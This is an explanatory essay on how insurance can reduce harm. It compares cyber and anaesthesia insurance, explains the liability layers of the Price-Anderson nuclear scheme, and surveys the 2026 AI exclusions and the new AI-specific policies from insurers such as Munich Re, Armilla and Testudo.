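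Insurers began with very little information about losses from cyberattacks. American states required companies to report leaks of personal data but not most other attacks, and companies kept quiet about those to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Early policies therefore covered little except data breaches. Insurers later built up their own records, but attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, caught insurers unprepared in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

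They were also poor at judging how careful a customer was. Questionnaires can show whether a company uses encryption and multi-factor authentication, but they often don't cover how the company has set these up, which may decide whether these measures stop an attack. Better checks cost money and annoy customers. When insurers wanted to look harder, brokers and clients pressed them to keep the process light, and insurers that refused risked losing business to competitors. Most ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium as before, like the plant in the worked example with a flat premium.

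Cyber insurers also had trouble learning from past attacks. After an attack, the insurer often supplies the lawyers who oversee the investigation, and they sometimes keep the findings from being written down because a future plaintiff could use them. As a result, the insurer may never learn which safeguards were in place when the attack succeeded. The anaesthesia committee, by contrast, could read nine years of claims and see what had gone wrong.

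Insurers may do direct harm by paying ransoms. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that these payments fund more attacks and more sophisticated ones, which increase the demand for insurance. It cites Avraham and Gilo (2022) for the broader claim that insurers can profit from a rise in risk because they earn premiums on it. The argument is plausible, but it is about incentives and does not measure how many attacks insurance has caused. Insurers also lose money when attacks surge unexpectedly, as happened in 2019 and 2020.

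Trout disputes how much the record proves, noting that insurers have recently adopted scans and compulsory safeguards and that cyber cover is now profitable. Trout adds that even crude premiums can help, because a firm that does more of a risky activity pays more. A premium that rises with the number of flights or the tonnage of oil does discourage exposure to accidents, but one that rises with revenue gives a company no reason to repair a vulnerable server. Profitability is also a poor measure of safety, since an insurer can make money on dangerous customers by charging them all enough.

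Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue the people who run a company, has a similar weakness. The legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that market in the 2000s and found that underwriters considered a company's governance when setting prices. After selling the policy, however, insurers neither monitored the company's governance nor controlled its legal defense costs. Insurers have a reason not to police executives, who have a large say in which insurer the company chooses.

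### Conditions for success

These cases suggest five conditions that make insurers more likely to reduce harm. The table compares a success, anaesthesia, with a failure, cyber insurance.

| Condition | Anaesthesia | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer can measure losses | Harvard's insurer had nine years of claims | Victims hid many attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods |
| The insurer can observe care | Anaesthetists either used the monitors or did not | Questionnaires missed how companies had set up their safeguards |
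| Insurers do not compete mainly on price | A captive and a joint underwriting association led the way | Strict insurers risked losing customers |
| Policy limits are high | Typical cover was $1 million a claim | Insurers were cautious about how much risk they took on |
| The law makes someone pay | Breaking a written standard almost guaranteed losing a lawsuit | Lawyers could keep damaging findings off the record |

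Anaesthesia meets every condition and cyber insurance fails every one, so we cannot tell from these two cases which conditions are essential. The Texas case helps, because bond companies there did not need to watch anyone drill. They could judge producers by their finances and past violations. A customer's record can therefore replace direct observation, but only if the customer has had enough small accidents to judge by. An insurer would learn very little from the record of a plant that might have one disaster in a thousand years.

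The role of competition is less clear than the table implies. Anaesthetists in Indiana and Wisconsin negotiated discounts from their insurers by pointing to safer practice, so ordinary bargaining spread the reward for using monitors. By then the profession had agreed on which precautions to take, and insurers could easily check them. Cyber insurers, by contrast, competed for customers before anyone had good evidence about which safeguards worked, and the easiest way to win a customer was to ask fewer questions. Competition seems to do the most damage while a precaution is unproven or hard to verify, or when disasters are rare, as they were before the Chicago fire.

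Policy limits matter most for rare, very large losses. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that one attack on a widely used operating system or cloud provider could hit thousands of policyholders at once, so insurers cannot spread the risk and are wary of selling large policies. Small policies, like the £100 boiler policies, give insurers little reason to inspect. American nuclear insurers address this problem by pooling capital and closely monitoring a small number of plants.

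A liability rule works only if the harm is discovered. Workers' compensation makes employers pay without proof of fault, yet some still benefit when an injured worker never files a claim. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that reporting rules help, and credits breach-notification laws with pushing cyber insurers back towards preventing harm, because the laws made it harder for companies to hide incidents. In 2022 Congress went further and passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think that it should have done so much sooner, and that it could have acted twenty years earlier if officials had not assumed that insurers would collect the data themselves.

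## How does nuclear insurance work under the Price-Anderson Act?

Nuclear power is about as hard to insure as any industry. The United States has only 94 working reactors, and they have had only one significant accident, so insurers have few customers and few claims to learn from. A much worse accident could cost tens of billions of dollars. Yet the owner of every large American reactor carries liability insurance under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has repeatedly extended. After an accident, a pool of insurers would pay first, and then the owners of all the country's large reactors would pay. Nobody has promised to pay for damage above a fixed total.

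### Why insurers would not cover reactors in full

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and the companies soon found that they could not buy enough insurance. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, explains why. Car insurers can work out premiums from past claims because they have many customers, whose accidents are frequent and moderately expensive. Reactor insurers had a handful of plants, no claims history and the possibility of a single enormous loss. They still rely mainly on underwriters' judgment to set prices.

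In 1956 a group of insurers formed a pool to share the risk and offered $60 million of coverage. No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, but the pool's offer was still far less than a bad accident might cost. Utilities did not want to risk their own assets for the difference, and neither did the companies that designed reactors and made the parts, since victims could sue them too. Representatives of General Electric and other firms testified to Congress in favor of a limit on liability.

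The utility in Shavell's example builds its nuclear plant and ignores any harm beyond its assets, but these companies would not build at all, possibly because an established company with other profitable business has much more to lose in a bankruptcy than a firm that exists to run one plant. The threat of ruin deterred such companies from building plants instead of encouraging them to take more care.

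### What the government promised, and when the promise ended

Under the original Act, operators bought the $60 million of insurance, and the government agreed to pay up to $500 million of their further liabilities per accident, a promise called an indemnity. The combined $560 million was also the most that victims could recover from the industry and the government.

In 1965 Congress reduced the government's share by one dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. In 1975 it required the owners of all large reactors to promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any one of them. Payments that policyholders make after an accident are called retrospective premiums. The cap stayed at $560 million, so each new reactor reduced the government's promise by $5 million. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, the owners' promises came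 to $400 million and the private policy had grown to $160 million. Together they reached the cap, and the federal indemnity for large operating reactors effectively ended.

| | Private insurance | Retrospective premiums | Federal indemnity | Cap on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60m | none | $500m | $560m |
| November 1982 | $160m | $400m | none | $560m |
| 2025 | $500m | $15.8bn | none | $16.3bn |

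The cap has risen since then because Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005. The NRC now adjusts the premium for inflation every five years.

Calling the Act a federal backstop for today's power reactors is therefore an easy mistake. Mark Holt makes it in the Congressional Research Service briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) when he writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor operators against damages above the cap. He correctly adds that Congress would have to approve any such payment and that the Act does not specify where the money would come from. In 1975 Congress committed itself to review any accident whose damages exceeded the cap and to take whatever action it thought necessary. Victims might well get help, as they did at Lac-Mégantic, but Congress has not promised any particular amount.

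The 1957 arrangement still applies to some smaller reactors. A power reactor below 100 megawatts needs a policy of between $4.5 million and $74 million, depending on its size and the population nearby, and the government covers further damage up to $560 million. Universities with research reactors are similarly indemnified for damage above $250,000. Some of the newest designs could fall under these rules. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has planned plants with up to six 77-megawatt units, and one policy of up to $74 million would cover all six. The Act also indemnifies contractors at the Energy Department's nuclear sites, under separate provisions.

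In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065, so newly licensed reactors can join the scheme until then. Reactors already in it stay covered for as long as they operate. In a draft of their report, Arceneaux and colleagues had recommended extending the Act by only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider it as old plants closed and new designs arrived. Congress made its largest increases in the industry's share when it renewed the Act in 1975, 1988 and 2005. It can still amend the Act at any time, but it will not have to consider another renewal until 2065.

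### A $30 billion accident

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $30 billion of damage to people and property nearby. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' own studies of the most extreme accidents and found estimates of about $6 billion to $57 billion for economic damage outside the plant.

The plant's insurance pays the first $500 million. The average premium for this policy is about $1.1 million a year for a site with a single reactor, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

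The second layer then comes into use. The owners of all 95 participating reactors, one of which has closed, owe the same amount per reactor, up to about $158 million, regardless of who caused the accident. These payments can provide $15 billion, but no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. That limits the total to about $2.3 billion a year, so the last of the money would arrive in the seventh year. A federal court must approve a plan for distributing the money before payments to claimants can exceed 15 per cent of the available funds.

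If the court finds that the money will run out, each owner owes up to 5 per cent more, or $7.9 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. No insurer or reactor owner owes the remaining $13.7 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay any of it. Victims could not claim on their own insurance either, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

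Some owners might also fail to pay. The insurers have agreed to advance up to $30 million to cover defaults after one accident, and can reclaim the money with interest. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the finances of a sample of reactor owners and concluded that they could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. The annual limit is near the bottom of that range, which protects the owners but makes victims wait.

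No American accident has exceeded the first layer. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. The insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. By the time the last lawsuits ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million, including $29 million in expenses.

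### Why victims claim against the operator

The Act channels liability to the operator, which means the operator's insurance pays for a nuclear accident no matter who caused it. The policy covers anyone who might be legally liable, except the federal government. After Three Mile Island, the insurance protected the plant's owners and the companies that had designed, supplied and maintained the equipment.

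Channelling lets victims make their claims in one place. It also lets insurers commit everything they are willing to risk at a site to a single policy. If every supplier bought its own nuclear policy, one accident could bring claims under dozens of them, and insurers would have to offer less on each.

Congress also made claims easier to prove. Since 1966, if the NRC declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators and their insurers give up most of their legal defenses. Victims must still prove their injury, its cost and that radiation caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. This is close to strict liability, although causation can be hard to prove for a cancer that appears decades later. Courts have generally rejected claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

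The drawback of channelling is that it removes the direct incentive for care that liability would give suppliers. A supplier whose faulty valve causes a meltdown owes the victims nothing, though its customers and the NRC can still insist on better valves.

### Who inspects the plants?

American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting association that had 23 member companies in 2019, issues all the private policies. Its members have steadily kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, from 31 per cent of the exposure under each policy in 1998 to 66 per cent in 2019.

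The association employs engineers who inspect plants and recommend improvements. It aims to protect its members by "reducing insurance risk and securing underwriting and rating information", according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Forbes (1980), an author from the association, wrote that its inspectors had turned to workers' radiation protection because claims over routine exposure were becoming a more realistic source of losses. Later claims support that judgment. By the end of 2018 the insurers had paid about $522 million in claims and expenses, less than a seventh of it for Three Mile Island. Most of the claims concerned workers' exposure or normal releases from plants.

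Underwriters set each plant's premium according to its type, size, location, containment and operating record. They compare each reactor's record with the others' and give discounts or add charges accordingly. However, size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator can do little to change either once the plant is running.

About three-quarters of each premium goes into a reserve fund. Ten years later the insurers return part of that money, depending on claims across the whole industry. In 2018 they refunded $53 million, or 92 per cent of the reserve premiums from 2008. An operator therefore benefits when other plants avoid claims, but the refund does little to reward its own precautions.

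A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), has more to lose from a meltdown than the liability insurers do. It is a mutual whose members are nuclear utilities, and it covers damage to their plants. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. The NRC responded by requiring at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating each reactor site. The NRC lists NEIL as the only company that now provides this insurance.

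NEIL uses staff and contract nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses, according to the rating agency AM Best. It can also charge a retrospective premium of up to ten times a member's annual premium, though it never has, and members must have a good credit rating or provide collateral in case it does. NEIL reinsures about 27 per cent of the liability exposure under the association's policies, so its members share in those losses too.

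After Three Mile Island, the industry founded a third body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose teams inspect plants and spread good practice among them. INPO sells no insurance, but Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. An operator that left INPO could therefore lose access to NEIL's coverage, including the cleanup insurance that the NRC requires.

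INPO can also pressure individual executives. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* in which a utility had ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Directors' and officers' insurers had no comparable power over executives.

### Have insurers and INPO made plants safer?

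Insurers have raised the limit on their policies, which is some evidence that plants are safer. The limit rose from $140 million to $160 million after Three Mile Island, and from $200 million to $300 million in 2003, when the September 11 attacks had unsettled much of the insurance market. Companies are unlikely to put more money at risk on plants that they think are becoming more dangerous. After inflation, though, the limit was lower in 2017 than it had been six decades earlier. In 2019 dollars, the first policies covered $546 million and the 2017 policies covered $450 million.

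Refunds are similarly mixed evidence. The insurers returned 21.5 per cent of the reserve premiums from 1989 and 92 per cent of those from 2008. Claims costs fell over that period, but refunds also reflect the cost of lawsuits, and Congress and the courts were changing the rules for lawsuits. We can learn very little from refunds about the chance of a meltdown, because one would hardly ever show up in the claims.

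Better evidence comes from smaller events that could have led to serious accidents. The NRC tracks these events, and Arceneaux and colleagues report that they declined over the ten years to 2020, except in two categories that stayed level. The NRC took this as a sign that its oversight was working. Insurers and INPO could make the same claim for themselves, because every plant was subject to all three at once. There were no uninsured reactors to compare with, as there were uninsured producers in the Texas oil industry.

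The private bodies also depend on the state for much of their influence. Operators buy cleanup insurance because the NRC requires it, and the liability insurers use a plant's regulatory record to help set its premium. INPO's warning to the utility's board was more serious because the NRC had also seen it. Trout reports that commentators have found INPO very effective, and lists a constant threat of government action among the reasons, along with peer pressure and the industry's shared dependence on public trust.

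Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, describes the system as a partnership between the government, insurers and power companies, and traces its effect on safety through the Act's successive renewals. A history like this can show how each partner influenced the plants but cannot easily separate their contributions. Most plausibly, state regulation accounts for a large part of the improvement, and insurers and INPO add to it through extra inspections and a way to discipline poor managers. Nobody has shown that private pressure alone would have achieved the same.

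### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Critics argue that the liability cap spares operators the full cost of their worst accidents, so nuclear electricity looks cheaper than it is. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from AIER, an American free-market institute, argues that the market should determine both insurance and safety, with no tax preferences or government grants.

Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to fail, at 5 per cent over ten years. If this refers to all 94 reactors together, as its size suggests, each reactor has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of core damage each year. The worst accident in the owners' studies would cost $56.8 billion, about $40.5 billion of it above the cap. If every case of core damage cost that much, the loss above the cap would average roughly $2.2 million per reactor per year. That is twice the premium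 for a single-reactor site, but less than 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour produced by a typical reactor.

Most accidents that damage a reactor's core would do much less harm, as Three Mile Island did, so on these assumptions the true figure is lower. But the assumptions may be too optimistic. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where a tsunami damaged several reactors, cost more than $200 billion. With losses on that scale, the same calculation gives nearly $10 million per reactor. The probability is also uncertain because it comes from engineering models of accidents that have hardly ever happened.

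Estimates also depend on what counts as the subsidy. The calculation above measures the average loss that falls on victims or taxpayers. Operators save more than that, because insurers charge extra for risks they cannot measure and might refuse to sell the additional cover. The industry still considers the cap a precondition for building new reactors, which suggests that it values the cap highly.

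Supporters reply that the Act has provided a reliable source of compensation at very little public cost. The low cost so far is a weak argument, because a promise to limit liability for rare disasters can be valuable for decades before a disaster happens. The compensation argument is stronger, because in 2019 the American system had $13.4 billion in private money available for an accident, more than the next ten countries combined. Germany had about $2.8 billion, Japan $1.1 billion and China $48 million.

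Trout, who proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, also argues that a liability cap improves on unlimited liability if it is well above the value of an operator's assets and insurance is compulsory. Without a cap, an operator could still pay no more than its assets are worth. The argument is persuasive about compensation for victims, since a bankrupt utility would rarely leave them $16.3 billion. It is less persuasive about the operator's incentives to prevent accidents, because the operator at fault pays only its own share of that sum.

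### Do equal shares weaken deterrence?

The retrospective premium is the same for every large reactor, however well its owner runs it. The yearly charge for belonging to this layer was also flat, at $30,000 per reactor in 2019. Under a rule for small reactors, a plant with six 120-megawatt units counts as one reactor, which cuts its maximum payment from $995.6 million to $165.9 million. These amounts depend on how many reactors the law counts an owner as having, with no adjustment for how dangerous the reactors are.

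The precaution in the earlier example cost $5 million a year and halved a 0.1 per cent chance of a $50 billion accident. Even if underwriters could see its full benefit, an operator with one reactor would save at most $250,000 a year on its $500 million policy. The operator would also have to pay a retrospective premium of up to $165.9 million after its own accident, and halving the chance of that is worth another $83,000 a year. The total of about $333,000 is less than the $500,000 that the uninsured firm in the example stood to gain, and far below the precaution's $5 million cost.

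An operator has other reasons to prevent a meltdown, because the company would lose the reactor, the income from it and probably its regulator's confidence. The cleanup bill at Three Mile Island suggests that these losses can matter more to an owner than claims from the public. But they are the same whether an accident does $1 billion or $50 billion of damage to the surrounding area, so they give the operator little reason to pay for precautions that only protect its neighbors.

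The industry as a whole has a much stronger incentive. Together, the owners would have to pay up to $15.8 billion, so halving the chance of the accident saves them about $7.9 million a year, more than the precaution costs. Each owner therefore has little reason to take the precaution at its own plant but good reason to want every other owner to take it. INPO's inspections let the owners act on that shared interest.

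This incentive is stronger for companies that own many reactors. A company with 20 of the 95 reactors would pay 21 per cent of the second layer, so the precaution at one of its plants would save it about $1.7 million a year in retrospective premiums. Congress could strengthen the incentive for all owners by basing each reactor's share on its operating record, which the insurers already assess for the first layer.

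## Why are insurers excluding AI, and what do the new AI policies require?

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, as they did with nuclear accidents, and separate AI cover is new and limited. Until recently, most insurers covered harm from AI without charging extra for it, so careful customers paid the same premium as careless ones. An exclusion leaves the customer with the whole loss, which deters carelessness only in firms that know about the exclusion and could pay for the loss.

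### How insurers came to cover AI without meaning to

Before 2025, hardly any general business policies mentioned AI, even to exclude it. Under such a policy, the insurer will often have to pay if a chatbot libels somebody or if a part designed by an AI tool breaks and injures a worker. This is called silent cover, meaning the policy covers the risk only because it neither names nor excludes it. Affirmative cover names the risk and states that the insurer will pay for it.

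Insurers had the same problem with hacking. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that led to claims on policies written without hacking in mind. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then told its insurers to state explicitly by 2020 whether their property reinsurance covered cyber losses. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees AI following the same pattern, but faster.

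Silent cover does little for safety because insurers do not price it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper recommends that governments license private verifiers for AI, and its sponsor, Fathom, is an organisation that promotes this approach. The paper's facts about insurers do not depend on that recommendation, but its forecasts of what will happen without verifiers warrant more caution.

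AI can be involved in a loss without being its legal cause. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after criminals impersonated its executives with AI-generated video. That loss could count as theft, a cyberattack or an employee's mistake, and each would fall under a different policy. Leung and colleagues therefore think silent cover is a harder problem for AI than it was for hacking.

### What the exclusions remove

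Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Three ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Each is an optional endorsement, a document that amends a policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them.

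| Form | Cover it amends | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes libel, invasion of privacy and some copyright claims over advertisements. An insurer that uses only CG 40 48 would still pay if a chatbot's bad advice led to a physical injury.

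The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system with the "ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", an association of American insurance agents. "Responses" is broad. Lyons gives the example of a factory's camera system that wrongly approves a whole run of defective goods. It creates no pictures or text, but an insurer could argue that its pass or fail signal is a response. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading case yet shows how courts will read the exclusions.

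W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability insurance. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, so a customer could lose cover because a supplier used AI. It also excludes claims that the customer failed to recognise someone else's AI-generated material. CSIS points out that a plaintiff need only allege that AI was involved for the insurer to invoke the clause. A customer could therefore lose cover over a false allegation.

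In July 2026, Verisk was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some insurers had already included autonomous agents in their own definitions of generative AI, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026).

Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, argues that without exclusions an underwriter might refuse a risky customer altogether. An exclusion lets a bakery that uses a chatbot keep its cover for burns and falls. But a broad clause could remove cover for much more than the risks that worry the underwriter. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

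### How many policies exclude AI?

State-licensed insurers generally have to file new policy wording with regulators. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. But Insuraviews, which analyses insurers' filings, told Big "I" that seven insurers accounted for over 60 per cent of these filings early in the year.

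Regulators rarely objected. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Insuraviews reported an approval rate of about 41 per cent and a refusal rate below 1 per cent. The two approval rates are compatible if the remaining filings were still pending, because regulators would then have approved nearly all the filings they had decided. The forms they rejected were too broad, defined generative AI badly, conflicted with new state AI laws or removed the insurer's duty to defend the customer in court.

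An insurer does not have to use an exclusion once it is approved. Big "I" describes a filed form as a tool that insurers keep in reserve and might apply only to customers they consider risky. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion and said it had no current plans to use it.

There is less evidence about how many policies contain an exclusion. In July 2026 Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted ISO's forms. In August *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion "records" in force. A month later the headline of another Rosanes article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, referred to general liability policies instead of records. A record is not necessarily a policy, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Even several thousand policies would be a small share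 of those that American businesses hold.

Recamara (2026) reported in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that by October brokers were urging businesses to check whether their insurance still covered AI. In November Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked for them. Insurers were clearly using exclusions by the end of 2026, but nobody appears to have published a reliable count. In 2025 George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells cover for businesses whose insurers exclude AI, had predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately.

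About 40 per cent of the AI exclusions that Insuraviews examined applied to umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after an ordinary policy has reached its limit. A business with such an exclusion may still be covered for moderate AI losses but not for the largest ones. Other insurers cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small fraction of the policy limit. Both methods reduce what the insurer could lose in a disaster, which gives it less reason to help prevent one.

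CSIS argues that a business may treat an uninsurable activity as if it were illegal. The paper's best example is from 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly every major oil terminal demands proof of liability insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. A business with an AI exclusion, by contrast, still has a policy to show its customers and can go on using AI, much as some Victorian steam users kept boilers that insurers had rejected. An exclusion would restrict AI use far more if large customers started asking suppliers for proof of AI cover.

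### Why AI does badly on the insurers' own test

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI in 2025.

| Criterion | The difficulty with generative AI | Does it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Without systematic testing, insurers cannot tell whether failures occur by chance | No |
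| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt many businesses | Yes |
| Average loss | Fines and damage to reputation can make a single incident very expensive | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Insurers have little data now but should see enough losses in the medium term | No |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, which small firms may not be able to afford | No |
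| Policy limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | Cover might pay for biased or harmful content | No |
| Legal permissibility | The law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing | No |

Five of the six criteria that AI does not fail still pose some difficulty. Loss frequency probably poses little, because the Association expects the shortage of claims to ease. CSIS's paper mistakenly lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the failures at the start, but gives the right verdicts later. The Association calls its ratings inherently subjective. It considers older kinds of AI, which make narrow predictions from existing data, relatively insurable.

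CSIS illustrates the average-loss problem with several cases. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while the AI developer Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes both losses, and the Arup fraud, to systems generating false content, but impersonators defrauded Arup, and Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books. These are different risks, and an insurer that priced them separately would face a narrower range of losses in each.

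There is better evidence that insurers lack information about how their customers use AI. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, surveyed 144 people in the market and found that most answers rested on opinion, because underwriters collected little data on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters and businesses answered different questions, so the gap at most suggests that underwriters overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk.

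AI insurance may already face adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 business insurance customers in six countries, firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more willing to pay for cover. Some of these firms may have become more careful since, while others may still run the systems that failed. An insurer that cannot inspect those systems has to charge both groups the same price.

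### One model, thousands of claims

More data and better inspection could reduce the problems with average loss and information, but would do less about the maximum possible loss, because many businesses rely on the same few AI models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million AI claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims, worth $100 million, and will very rarely see more than 130. It can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and hold about $30 million in reserve for bad years.

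Now suppose that every customer uses the same model and that the claims come from a flaw in it, which has a 1 per cent chance of appearing each year. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it needs nearly $10 billion in reserve. If the investors providing it want an 8 per cent return, that adds almost $800 million a year to the insurer's costs, about eight times the average claims. The premium rises from a little over $10,000 to nearly $90,000.

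Real groups of customers fall somewhere between these cases, because they use several models in different ways and many failures are local. But even a modest shared risk can account for most of the cost of cover. Reinsurance helps less than usual, because a reinsurer that takes on risk from many insurers would be exposed to the same few models through all of them. Conventional software has already failed this way. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at thousands of unrelated organisations at once.

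Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Leung and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after classifying public information on 55 kinds of AI threat and 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that concentration in a few models was the only truly new obstacle to insurance they found.

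The developer's contract often leaves most of the loss with the business that used the model, or with that business's insurer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. A customer that pays $50,000 a year and suffers $1 million of damage could therefore recover at most $50,000. Several developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but not claims over injuries, discrimination or fraud.

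Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers, at least until someone can insure them. This would be prudent for any one insurer, but if all of them did it, customers' insurers would lose no money when a developer's mistake hit thousands of businesses, so they would have no financial reason to press the developer to prevent it.

### Policies that name AI

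A handful of insurers and start-ups now sell affirmative AI cover. CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is ample for a shop with a chatbot but far less than the amounts at stake in the largest AI lawsuits. Insurers seldom publish their contracts, so Leung and colleagues relied mainly on product pages, filings and press reports. They treat their count of covered risks as an upper bound.

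The oldest of these products is aiSure, from the German reinsurer Munich Re, which has insured against declining model performance since 2018. Munich Re's experts examine the model and base the price on its error rate. Some versions cover the customer's own financial losses and pay without a lawsuit when the AI fails in a way the contract specifies. Munich Re insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lender's tool normally misjudges 2 per cent of mortgage applications, and the policy pays $2,000 for each error above that rate. If the tool misjudges 500 out of 10,000 applications, 300 more than expected, the lender receives $600,000.

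This design rewards care directly, because a model with fewer errors costs less to insure, but it only works if the customer and the insurer agree on what an error is. An employee at the insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the Geneva Association's report, notes that a general-purpose language model answers so many kinds of question that insurers cannot foresee all the ways it might fail. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes a similar problem with an image generator, whose picture may not be what the user expected. Counting such failures takes judgment, and the customer and the insurer may disagree.

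Armilla, which writes policies backed by the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers legal costs and damages when a model underperforms. The coverage includes hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact), other errors and some regulatory violations. A policy based on underperformance needs an agreed level of normal performance, so Armilla has to learn something about a model before insuring it.

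Testudo asks less of its customers. Its policy pays for claims that third parties make during the policy period over financial loss, defamation, copyright infringement, physical injury, property damage or leaked data caused by AI output, which restores most of the cover that ISO's broadest exclusion removes. Testudo planned to insure only businesses that use other companies' AI, and to turn away developers and vendors that customise a model. It provides reports on a customer's exposure and tracks AI lawsuits, but it promised buyers that it would not conduct invasive, time-consuming audits. This makes the policy easy to sell, but Testudo has the same weakness as the early cyber insurers, who knew too little about their customers to reward the careful ones.

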